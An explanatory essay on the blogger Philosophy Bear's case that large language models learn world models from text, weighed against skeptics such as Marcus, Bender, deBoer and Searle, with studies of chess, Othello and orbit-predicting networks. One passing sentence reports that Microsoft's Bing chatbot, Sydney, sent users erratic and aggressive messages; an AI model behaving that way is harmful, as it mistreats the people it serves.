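# Philosophy Bear's defence of large language models against skeptics

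## Who is Philosophy Bear, and what were the skeptics saying?

Philosophy Bear is the pen name of a left-wing philosophy blogger who has argued since 2019 that large language models understand something of the world. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, using a corpus, or body of text, that for recent models includes much of the public internet. Philosophy Bear holds that a network that has learned to predict text very well has probably acquired a world model, an internal structure whose parts and relations match those of things in the world and which the network uses to produce its answers. Skeptics including the psychologist Gary Marcus, the linguist Emily Bender and the essayist Freddie deBoer deny this. The two sides disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about what "understanding" means, and they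 have not always been arguing about the same thing.

### The essays

Most of the blog has nothing to do with language models, though essays on them appear from time to time. In the autumn of 2025, Philosophy Bear wrote about fare-dodging by the poor, creatine, whether speech can be violence, and the jobs that AI might eliminate.

Philosophy Bear says they drafted the earliest essay in 2019, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-2, but decided it was not good enough to publish. A couple of weeks later, they read that the blogger Scott Alexander had trained GPT-2 to play chess. This gave them the example they had lacked, and they changed their mind.

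On 11 June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient (recounted by Gorr in *AI & Human Interaction*). In their next essay, Philosophy Bear responded by tentatively suggesting that such a model might contain simulations of persons. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they wrote *ChatGPT understands language*. *ChatGPT understands language* answers Marcus and deBoer by name and gives the fullest version of the argument that a good model of text is also a model of the world.

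All three essays also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. Philosophy Bear reposted the 2019 essay there with edits marked 2022, and explained that they were gathering their work on AI for a free online volume. In two of the edits they promised further discussion later in the volume. They reposted the LaMDA essay as *Republishing an old essay in light of current news on Bing's AI*, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began sending users erratic and aggressive messages. That repost links to a New York Times article of 16 February 2023, so it dates from that day or later. It is unclear whether the volume appeared. The blog has a tab for collected writings, but its front page in November 2025 showed no book on AI.

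"You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it" is a later, more political piece. It argues against describing language models as "autocomplete on steroids" and is aimed at readers on the author's own side of politics. According to *bear discovers fire*, a critical blog reply that quotes its main points, it was provoked by a remark on a left-wing podcast. The piece probably dates from 2024, since the reply treats machine-written passages in peer-reviewed journals as a new scandal. In February 2026, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained of the same attitude, reporting that the left as a movement had largely refused to engage seriously with the technology.

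### Next-token prediction, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

All the GPT models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the words "Because copper is a metal, it is a good conductor of", a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.6 to "electricity", 0.3 to "heat" and almost nothing to "music" (the figures are invented). The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains that ChatGPT writes essays by repeating these steps.

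During training, the network predicts tokens in text that people have written. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.5 when *p* is 0.6 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across billions of tokens. If the network comes to encode facts about copper, it does so because they help it predict the next token, not because anyone programmed them in.

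GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on about eight million web pages, which its developers found by following links that Reddit users had voted up, according to Joho the Blog's *Automating our hardest things*. Its grasp of words was patchy. In *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a LessWrong writer asked it to define "decapitated". Its answers included "cut off", "to be killed" and "to fall from high altitude", and only occasionally mentioned a head.

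GPT-3 followed in 2020, with nearly the same design and 175 billion parameters. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples typed into the prompt, without further training. Academic philosophers noticed, and by July 2020 *Philosophers On GPT-3* had collected short responses from contributors including David Chalmers and Amanda Askell.

To make ChatGPT, OpenAI took a model that could already predict text and trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns from these choices to score any answer, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls this second network a model of human preferences.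 *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reported that by mid-2023 this training had become the central method for refining the leading models. A model trained this way still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply track what people on the internet would have written next.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training data. It was markedly more capable than its predecessors and accepted images as well as text. The image input complicates any appeal to GPT-4 in this debate, because Philosophy Bear's main argument is about what a system can learn from text alone.

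### How the 2019 essay began

Philosophy Bear at first assumed that a computer would make no progress on hard language problems by learning from text alone. It would need to combine text with sight and hearing to work out how things in the world relate to one another. Philosophy Bear called this assumption the multi-modality thesis. It is a claim about grounding, the connection of words to the things they are about through perception, action or some other route outside language. Philosophy Bear thought science fiction had encouraged the assumption by presenting fluent language as the last thing a machine would master, long after it had a picture of the world from other sources.

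Two results changed their mind. One was progress on Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", paired with the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". The reader has to say who "they" are in each.

Grammar doesn't show which noun "they" refers to, because both nouns are plural and either could be the subject of either verb. A rule such as "choose the noun that comes first" gets one version right and the other wrong, so it does no better than chance. Human readers rely on knowing that councils issue permits, that demonstrators ask for them, and that a council has a reason to refuse if it fears violence or if the demonstrators advocate it. So "they" are the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators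 in the second. None of this knowledge is stated in the sentence, which is why researchers had proposed the schemas as a more rigorous replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. In 2018, as Philosophy Bear remembered it, major progress still looked as if it might be decades away, but a year later programs were scoring close to human level.

The other result came from the New York Regents science exam, where a program had scored 90% on the eighth-grade questions that did not involve diagrams. One question asked whether a magnet, filter paper, a balance or a voltmeter would best separate iron filings from black pepper. Another asked which process in an apple tree results mainly from cell division. Philosophy Bear suggested that for a program to answer hundreds of such questions without learning from text, an engineer would have to build a "nightmare"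 of separate models, most of them by hand.

These results count against the multi-modality thesis, though less heavily than the essay implies. The exam score leaves out the diagram questions, where a system without sight would be expected to do worst. The program that took the exam, Aristo from the Allen Institute for AI, combined language models with other question-answering methods. The best Winograd scores of 2019 came from relatives of GPT-2 that engineers had trained further on examples of the task, so neither result shows what next-token prediction achieves by itself. Still, the networks that contributed most to these results had learned from text and had never seen a magnet or a demonstration. According to the strong form of the thesis, such networks could not have succeeded. Philosophy Bear retracted the thesis only in part, allowing that it might hold for some kinds of problem, but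 for "far fewer" than they and many others had supposed.

### What the skeptics claimed

Skeptics could accept all these scores. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner point out that the dispute over language models continues a much older one about whether we can learn anything about minds from artificial neural networks, and that good performance had not settled the older dispute either.

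The most famous phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities of how words combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that when the output seems meaningful, the reader has supplied the meaning. People make sense of a sentence by working out what its writer intended, and they do this by habit even when there is no writer.

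Much of the paper concerns the energy and money that large models consume, the prejudices in corpora too big for anyone to inspect, and the harm that follows when people take fluent text on trust. Its argument about meaning is hard to answer with a test score, because if Bender and her co-authors are right that readers supply the meaning, a more fluent model is only a more convincing and more dangerous parrot.

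Marcus bases his case on the mistakes language models make. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been giving the models short written problems and publishing their mistakes, and in August 2020 the two concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". Scott Alexander objected in 2022 that each new model solved many of the problems its predecessor had failed. Marcus replied that summer in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that newer models were more likely to answer correctly, but said they still had the same underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". They had seen more data about how people string words together, he wrote, which helps a pattern-matcher without giving it comprehension. If language models alone ever overcame their weakness at understanding the physical and psychological world, he wrote, "I can retire". He limited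 his criticism to language models working alone, and was more hopeful about hybrids that combine them with symbolic systems, which are programs that reason with explicit facts and rules.

Marcus claims that language models lack understanding, that they are unreliable, and that making them bigger will not help. None of these claims entails the others, though people often treat them as one. A pocket calculator is reliable but understands nothing, and a tired physics student can understand mechanics and still get answers wrong. Marcus connects the claims by arguing that the models make mistakes because they have no model of the world, and that scaling cannot supply one because it only adds more word sequences. As he put it, "a crumbling house follows from a rotten foundation". His argument implies a prediction about larger models, which is the part of his position that could be tested on later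 systems.

Other skeptics' arguments depended less on how well the models performed. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each new GPT would avoid the last one's blunders, but added that success would not show that human language works the way a GPT does. DeBoer went further in the passage that *ChatGPT understands language* quotes and attacks. He accepted that ChatGPT handles Winograd sentences easily but denied that a theory of the world "resides" anywhere inside it. The kind of evidence that had overturned Philosophy Bear's expectations in 2019 made no difference to him, because he was asking how the system reached its answers, not how many it got right.

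Philosophy Bear sometimes blurs these positions too. In the ChatGPT essay, they present the skeptics as holding that a next-word predictor cannot truly understand language, and that this "original sin" limits how good such models can become. That conflates the claim about understanding with the claim about scaling, and it leaves out Marcus's evidence, which came from watching models fail. Their own thesis, that GPT understands both language and the world, "even if imperfectly", is more careful. A commenter on LessWrong replied that GPT-3's model of the world is certainly inaccurate, as any person's is, but that it is a different and much more doubtful claim to say GPT-3 has no such model. A list of blunders is enough to show inaccuracy, but to reach his conclusion Marcus also needs to show that the blunders come from having no model rather than a poor one.

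## Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

Philosophy Bear agrees with the skeptics that GPT works by predicting the next token. They disagree about what a network must contain to do that well. The core of Philosophy Bear's case is an argument that appears in the 2019 essay and again, slightly altered, in the ChatGPT essay:

1. Patterns in text mirror patterns in the world.
2. A language model models the patterns in text.
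3. If X models Y and Y models Z, each faithfully enough, then X models Z.

Here X is the language model, Y the text and Z the world. If the steps hold, a good enough model of text is also a model of the world, even if it has had no other contact with the world. Philosophy Bear called the idea "far from original". When they reposted the 2019 essay, they quoted another LessWrong writer, Dragon God, who had put it in nearly the same words.

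### From text to the world

The first step relies on isomorphism, in which relations among one set of things mirror relations among another. In Dragon God's example, "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals.

People also write plenty of falsehoods. In a footnote, Philosophy Bear concedes that, strictly, only true sentences mirror the world, but adds that most sentences people utter are at least approximately true. This doesn't fully fix the argument, because even a corpus of true sentences would give a skewed picture. Writers rarely mention that a sheep is white, so anyone counting phrases would think black sheep are more common than they are.

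The ChatGPT essay makes a better version of the argument. Philosophy Bear argues there that a model which predicts text very well must capture the process that produced the text, including the writers' own theory of the world. People tend to remark on odd sheep, for example, and a model of those people can allow for this. But the model's connection to sheep then depends on what people believe about them.

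Philosophy Bear gives three examples of text mirroring the world. The first is word2vec, a program that assigns each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Words that occur near similar words get similar numbers, and the differences between lists can also carry meaning. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is close to the numbers for "queen". Even *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), a programmer's skeptical essay, accepts this as a sign that language models learn some things about the world.

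The second example is translation learned without any translated sentences. Researchers matched words across two languages by comparing how words cluster within each language. The two patterns could hardly line up unless something common had shaped both. The world is the obvious candidate, although shared human interests would have a similar effect.

The third is the chess-playing GPT-2 that prompted Philosophy Bear to publish. GPT-2 had only games written as strings of moves, with no picture of a board. In such strings, as Philosophy Bear put it, the rules of chess become the "grammar" of chess notation. They left open whether GPT-2 could analyse a position or had merely memorised openings. They also admitted that everyday language has a "woollier" relation to things like pine cones and desire than chess notation has to chess.

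### How faithful is faithful enough?

In 2019 Philosophy Bear wrote, without qualification, that models are transitive. The ChatGPT essay added the condition that each model must be "sufficiently faithful". The argument needs this condition because a rough copy of a rough map may be useless.

Correlation gives a simple illustration, which is not in the essays. Suppose X and Y correlate at *a*, and Y and Z at *b*. The lowest possible correlation between X and Z is

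*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If both correlations are 0.7, the minimum correlation between X and Z is 0.49 − 0.51, or −0.02. So X can track Y fairly well, and Y can track Z fairly well, while X and Z are uncorrelated. If both are 0.95, the minimum is 0.9025 − 0.0975, or about 0.81.

The argument fails if X captures only the parts of Y that have nothing to do with Z. Much of the structure in text is of this kind. A network can use spelling, grammar, stock phrases and genre conventions to predict the next token fairly well without representing anything about magnets or city councils. The argument therefore depends mostly on what counts as "faithfully enough", and neither essay offers a way to measure it.

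Somebody who says that a language model has "a model of the world" could mean any of several kinds of model, which differ in the questions they can answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of these devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions, but only a gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell counts word2vec among the maps.

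### DeBoer and VisionPredictor

DeBoer complained that ChatGPT has no place where a theory of the world "resides", because it produces its output by association. Philosophy Bear replied with a parody about an imaginary computer called VisionPredictor, which has learned to predict which patches of colour will follow others. The parody repeats deBoer's paragraph almost word for word, but applies it to VisionPredictor. It says that VisionPredictor may do very well on its tests, but has no theory of the world, only an impossibly complicated matrix of associations between patches.

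Philosophy Bear thinks nobody would say that a system trained to predict video frames can learn nothing about the world. If a chair is in one frame, a chair will probably be in the next, at an angle that depends on how the camera moved. A system that predicts such things well has presumably formed something like a theory of chairs. Philosophy Bear asks why text should be different, and suspects that people who think it is are generalising from cases with very little text. If someone tells you that all qubos are shrimbos and all shrimbos are tubis, you learn nothing about what any of them are. But you might learn something from billions of words, each tied to thousands of others.

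The parody works against deBoer's argument as he stated it. "It is only association" can't show that a system lacks a theory of the world, since the same could be said of anything that learns by prediction. But the parody doesn't show that ChatGPT has such a theory. To argue that it does, Philosophy Bear adds the claim that training will push a network towards a model of the world if that is the only viable way to predict accurately enough. Whether it is the only way is an empirical question, both for colours and for words.

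The same reply can be used against the "stochastic parrot" view, although neither essay names the 2021 paper. The 2019 essay was first drafted two years before that paper, and the 2022 edits don't mention it. Philosophy Bear was answering people who call these programs glorified statistics about which words occur together, and replied that those statistics carry information about the world. This answers the objection that a language model has only word sequences to go on, but it doesn't address the paper's other argument, that meaning depends on a writer's intention to communicate.

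### What sight has that text lacks

Several LessWrong readers thought the comparison with vision was unfair. One pointed out that written assembly instructions for a simple object can be incomprehensible when a diagram would be clear, which is why engineers use technical drawings. If language is a poor model of the world, a good model of language won't be a good model of the world. This objection challenges the first step of the argument, and it has some force for shapes and spatial layouts.

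Another reader raised three main objections in a longer reply. The first was that no model can predict arbitrary text accurately, which the reader illustrated by mentioning, mid-comment, that they had drunk a Yuengling the day before and were waiting for their laundry. This objection is weak because a language model outputs probabilities, and it can assign sensible ones to brands of beer without knowing which one a stranger drank.

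The second objection was that sight is tied to things more directly than text is. Someone who sees what looks like a rock can walk round it, pick it up and drop it to hear the sound it makes, and the simplest explanation is that there is a rock. Philosophy Bear had already answered part of this by pointing out that the brain has to construct the sight of a table from patches of colour, using cues such as movement and the difference between what the two eyes see, even though seeing the table feels immediate. The essay has no answer to the point about picking up the rock. VisionPredictor only receives visual input, whereas people learn by acting and seeing what happens, which helps them tell causes from coincidences.

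The third objection was the most serious. Suppose you had never heard of human beings and received GPT's training data as meaningless symbols. Some crude statistical process might explain the patterns more simply than a planet full of people writing about their surroundings.

A different reader asked ChatGPT where a cube two feet on each side would fit in an average living room. Most of the answers were sensible, though ChatGPT also suggested putting it under a coffee table, which is usually too low. The reader then had the cube thrown onto the table and asked where the table would be one second after the collision. ChatGPT calculated that the 10 kg table would move off at 4 m/s, the same speed as the 1 kg cube that hit it, but the formula it used gives about 0.36 m/s. The reader concluded that ChatGPT had an approximate world model, like a dream in which objects have unstable properties,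 and blamed its lack of direct experience with moving things. An arithmetic mistake would explain the last answer equally well.

### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a cleaner test, because the "world" behind the text is small and the experimenter knows it exactly. In the 2022 edits, Philosophy Bear cited a chess experiment from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021). They trained a network with GPT-2's design from scratch on 200,000 games. Each move was written as a pair of squares, so "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moved to b5. They then gave the network an unfamiliar game, 51 to 100 moves long, followed by the starting square of the next move. If f1 holds a bishop, the network should name a square that the bishop can legally reach.

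It did so 97.7% of the time. With only 15,000 training games, that score fell to 74.0%. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked about a piece other than the one the player had moved, the score was 91.9%. They also asked the network directly where each type of piece stood, and it was right in at least 99.6% of cases. But for that test they had to add piece names to some of the training moves, so the result doesn't come from moves alone.

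Making legal moves is still only behaviour, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that there was a board, that two players took turns, or that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The researchers then trained a new network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on test games that included the missing opening, so it hadn't just memorised games.

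Next they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's reading of the board differed by one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used its internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited one. They counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the edited board, from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that could never arise in a real game.

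This experiment is the best evidence for Philosophy Bear's argument, and a reader linked The Gradient's article about it, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, in the LessWrong discussion. It gives deBoer an example of where a theory of a (very small) world resides. It also bears on the worry about the heap of symbols, because training produced an internal representation of a board even though nothing in the data mentioned one.

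Mitchell was not convinced at first. As she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the successful probes were small neural networks, powerful enough to work out the board from a record of the moves. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed. Then Neel Nanda and collaborators, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), trained linear probes to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and the probes reached 99.5% accuracy. Mitchell and some colleagues tried to disprove the result but could not.

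Mitchell still doubted that the network had the kind of model a person would use. In 2024 a group of student researchers had found that it seemed to work out the board from many local rules. One neuron, for example, represented the rule that if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty. Some of the rules are sometimes wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell called this a "bag of heuristics" and doubted that it would transfer to, say, a ten-by-ten board.

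### Good predictions from the wrong model

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built something close to VisionPredictor. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulations used Newton's law of gravitation to generate the orbits, so if accurate prediction forces a network to learn what lies behind the data, this network should have learned that law.

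They trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The best-fitting formulas were nonsense, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

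Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same thing in Othello. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawings often had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves. This fits the earlier result, since a probe that misreads 1.7% of squares gets about one square wrong per board.

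Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as plain numbers and added some noise during training. When the network was given only the last two positions, its activations encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it was given 100 positions, they instead encoded the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of orbits, and encoded the force less precisely. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

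An ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, so the Kepler-like network does have a model of its world, but that model can't predict what happens if the Sun gets heavier. This is a problem for the claim that prediction drives a network towards the theory behind the data. Training rewards whatever best predicts the available data, which may be the mechanism or a good summary of its effects.

Two papers have also challenged the chess results. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks, the best of which made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games. They then tested the networks against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game. One network trained on 16 million human games did so in only about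 38% of games, but this rose to 86% when play began after 60 random moves. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, also found that random legal play reveals errors that don't show up in human games, even in networks that were given the correct board at every move during training.

Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that in most of their networks, the board state a probe can read plays no causal role in choosing the move. This appears to contradict the Othello result, but the two studies used different methods. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer and relied on indirect measures to infer that it had no causal role. Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in several layers and saw the moves change. In their network, the board was also harder to read accurately from the last layer than from the two before it. The finding about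 illegal moves is better supported. These networks track the board well in familiar positions but badly in strange ones.

*LLMs aren't world models* makes the stronger claim that language models don't track the board at all. Its author played deliberately weak moves against a chatbot in August 2025, and it lost track of the pieces by move 9. *LLMs aren't world models* explains this by saying that knowing where the pieces are would help prediction "very marginally, if at all". The 2021 chess experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues suggests otherwise. Adding piece names to a small training set reduced the network's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next move, from 23.6 to 15.9. With the largest training set, perplexity fell only from 7.7 to 7.4, presumably because the network could already infer most of the piece positions without the names.

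Newer systems are also much better at chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports scores above 90% for GPT-5 on several types of puzzle where Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, mostly scored below 20%. But a puzzle starts from a set position, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of the pieces through a long game.

Evidence from ordinary language is harder to interpret than evidence from games. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates inside language models, and other work in which models failed to track changing situations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) still cites the Othello network as evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model.

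Ordinary text has one advantage over lists of moves or coordinates. The orbit network had to discover gravity from the positions of planets, whereas a language model's training text includes textbooks that state Newton's law. A model that has read the law may not apply it, but it has far more information to learn from. We can't tell from the strongest current systems how much a model could learn from text alone, because their developers also train them on images and reward them for solving problems.

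## Does having a model of the world amount to understanding it?

Even if a language model contains a model of the world, Philosophy Bear needs a further premise to conclude that it understands the world. The premise, given in the ChatGPT essay, is that someone who contains a detailed model of a thing, and can use that model to solve difficult problems about it, usually understands the thing to at least some degree.

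A skeptic can reject this premise while accepting everything the Othello experiment showed. A weather-forecasting computer contains a detailed model of the atmosphere and uses it to solve problems that no person could solve unaided, but few people would say that it understands the weather. Philosophy Bear could answer that it understands the weather a little. Or they could treat it as an exception, which the word "usually" allows for, but then they would have to explain why a language model isn't an exception too. The most promising explanation, which the essay doesn't develop, is that a forecasting program answers one kind of question in a form its programmers chose, while ChatGPT answers questions about many subjects, including magnets, councils and sheep, in whatever words the user picks.

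### Three reasons to think ChatGPT understands

Philosophy Bear gives three reasons for thinking that ChatGPT understands "the world behind the language". It is superb at behaving as if it does, it has enough adjustable parameters to hold a good model of the world, and nothing prevents a network from learning such a model from a very large corpus.

Only the claim about behaviour is evidence that ChatGPT has a world model, and something other than a world model can produce good behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that language models are not Blockheads because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Language models might still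 do well only on problems similar to those in their training data.

The points about parameters and learning show only that a world model is possible. A network with 175 billion parameters has room for one, but also for a great many memorised phrases. And a corpus may contain enough information to build a world model without training extracting it. These points are useful against somebody who thinks a text predictor could not have a world model even in principle. Once that objection is answered, a world model becomes a reasonable explanation of ChatGPT's behaviour. But none of the three reasons shows that having and using a world model amounts to understanding.

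### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle attacked a very similar premise in 1980. His target was a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give answers like this because it held a representation of what people know about restaurants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank said in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that the program could build a chain of causes representing what happened in the story. By 2015 he held that no computer could understand what it was told.

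Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined running such a program by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

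Philosophy Bear gave two short replies to the Chinese Room at the end of the 2019 essay. The first was that the argument is about understanding itself, not the ability to do things, so it is unclear that anything follows about what AI can do. This is right, and Searle could have agreed, since he stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. The reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese, but it weakens one argument for Marcus's position. Philosophy Bear reads Marcus as relying on the Chinese Room when he calls LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words". A thought experiment that assumes perfect answers gives no reason to expect bad ones, so Marcus needs other grounds for predicting that larger models will keep failing.

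The other reply was that the thought experiment "stacks the deck" by having the room find its answers in a lookup table. People might be more willing to say the room understood Chinese if it used a model of the world. Philosophy Bear credits this idea to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson.

This misreads Searle's paper. The program in the room is Schank's, which includes a representation of restaurants, and Searle says that his argument applies to any program. He even considers one that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, carried out by a man turning valves on water pipes, and denies that the man or the pipes understand anything. The reply works better as an explanation of why readers find the argument so convincing. They can easily picture the rules as a phrase book, though no phrase book could hold enough entries to answer the questions.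 With 3,000 characters there are about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ possible strings of 20 characters. Even if only one in a billion billion were a sensible question, the phrase book would need more entries than there are atoms in the Earth.

Philosophy Bear returned to the subject in 2022, soon after writing about LaMDA, in *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*. They combine the point about lookup tables with the most common reply to Searle, that the man is only one part of the room and the room as a whole may understand Chinese. They think it would, provided it used a model of the world. Besides a match of structure, they here require the room's inputs and outputs to be causally connected to the things it models "in the appropriate way".

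This condition brings back the problem of grounding, because the essay doesn't say which connections are appropriate. A language model is connected to hamburgers through people who have eaten and written about them. Millière and Buckner describe philosophers who think this may be enough for its words to refer to hamburgers. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, people today can refer to Aristotle because their use of the name goes back to him through a chain of speakers. A language model trained on those speakers' words might join the chain. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

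Searle had already answered the whole-room reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. Nothing in the system is now outside him, and Searle argues that he still doesn't understand Chinese. Philosophy Bear takes on a harder case than a memorised lookup table, which they could have dismissed as proving nothing. They imagine an operator who has memorised a collection of abstract shapes and moves them around in her mind according to rules to work out what to say in Chinese. The shapes correspond to things in the world, though she doesn't know it. Philosophy Bear argues that she has become two people, one of whom has no access to what the other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar, earlier argument by the philosopher David Cole, that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers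 will not be Searle's.

Searle anticipated this too. He wrote that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He would presumably say that a language model containing a world model is still manipulating symbols by their form, whatever those symbols correspond to.

But the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in his head understands Chinese, any more than a single neuron's ignorance proves that an English speaker doesn't understand English. Searle needs a further argument, which is that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down, so a simulation of understanding need not understand anything. Whether such a comparison holds depends on what is being simulated, since a simulated adding machine really does add. Searle thought the brain produces understanding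 biologically, as the body produces milk. Philosophy Bear is sympathetic to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, which would make understanding more like addition. They recommend functionalism as "probably our best current theory" but don't argue for it at length, so the case for understanding rests on a theory of mind that the essays mostly take for granted.

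The ChatGPT essay includes the fallback position that if GPT doesn't understand the world, the reason is not its lack of contact with anything outside language. Searle is closer to Philosophy Bear on this point than to many other skeptics. He thought that giving the computer cameras and motors would make no difference, because their signals would only be more symbols for the man in the Chinese Room to process. A skeptic who thinks that sight would give a language model understanding therefore can't rely on Searle's argument.

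### Could a language model contain people?

In *Regarding Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA is 'sentient', he might be right*, Philosophy Bear applies the same reasoning to the people who write the text, setting sentience aside as too elusive and asking whether LaMDA might contain persons. What people write next depends on what they believe, want and feel, so the most accurate way to predict it might be to simulate those states interacting. The network would need parts that affect one another roughly as beliefs and desires do, but they wouldn't have to be labelled "belief" or "desire". If a good enough simulation of a person is a person, LaMDA might create one or more persons whenever it predicts a token, though LaMDA itself would not be one of them.

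Philosophy Bear offers this "in a spirit of play and humility" and admits that the evidence is thin. They find it hard to imagine how else a network could predict something as complicated as human writing. They also cite a theory in psychology, defended by Alvin Goldman, that people predict others by simulating them.

But prediction doesn't always require simulation. A barista can predict a regular customer's order without simulating the customer's desires. Letters of complaint follow familiar patterns, and a network could learn those patterns without modelling anger. A commenter on the Chinese Room essay accused Philosophy Bear of treating possibilities as actualities. The accusation is a little unfair, since the LaMDA essay mostly claims that nobody can rule the simulations out, though that is far from showing that they exist.

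The conclusion is also more modest than the title. Philosophy Bear says that a simulation counts as a person only above some threshold of complexity and fidelity, and seriously doubts that LaMDA reaches it. Without a threshold, anyone who imagined what a friend would say might contain an extra person. Philosophy Bear compares being a person to being a heap, which has no sharp boundary, and treats the odd jumps in LaMDA's conversations as signs of a crude simulation. They also don't rely on LaMDA's statements that it was sentient. A reader on LessWrong suggested that when a chatbot talks about itself, it may just be playing another character.

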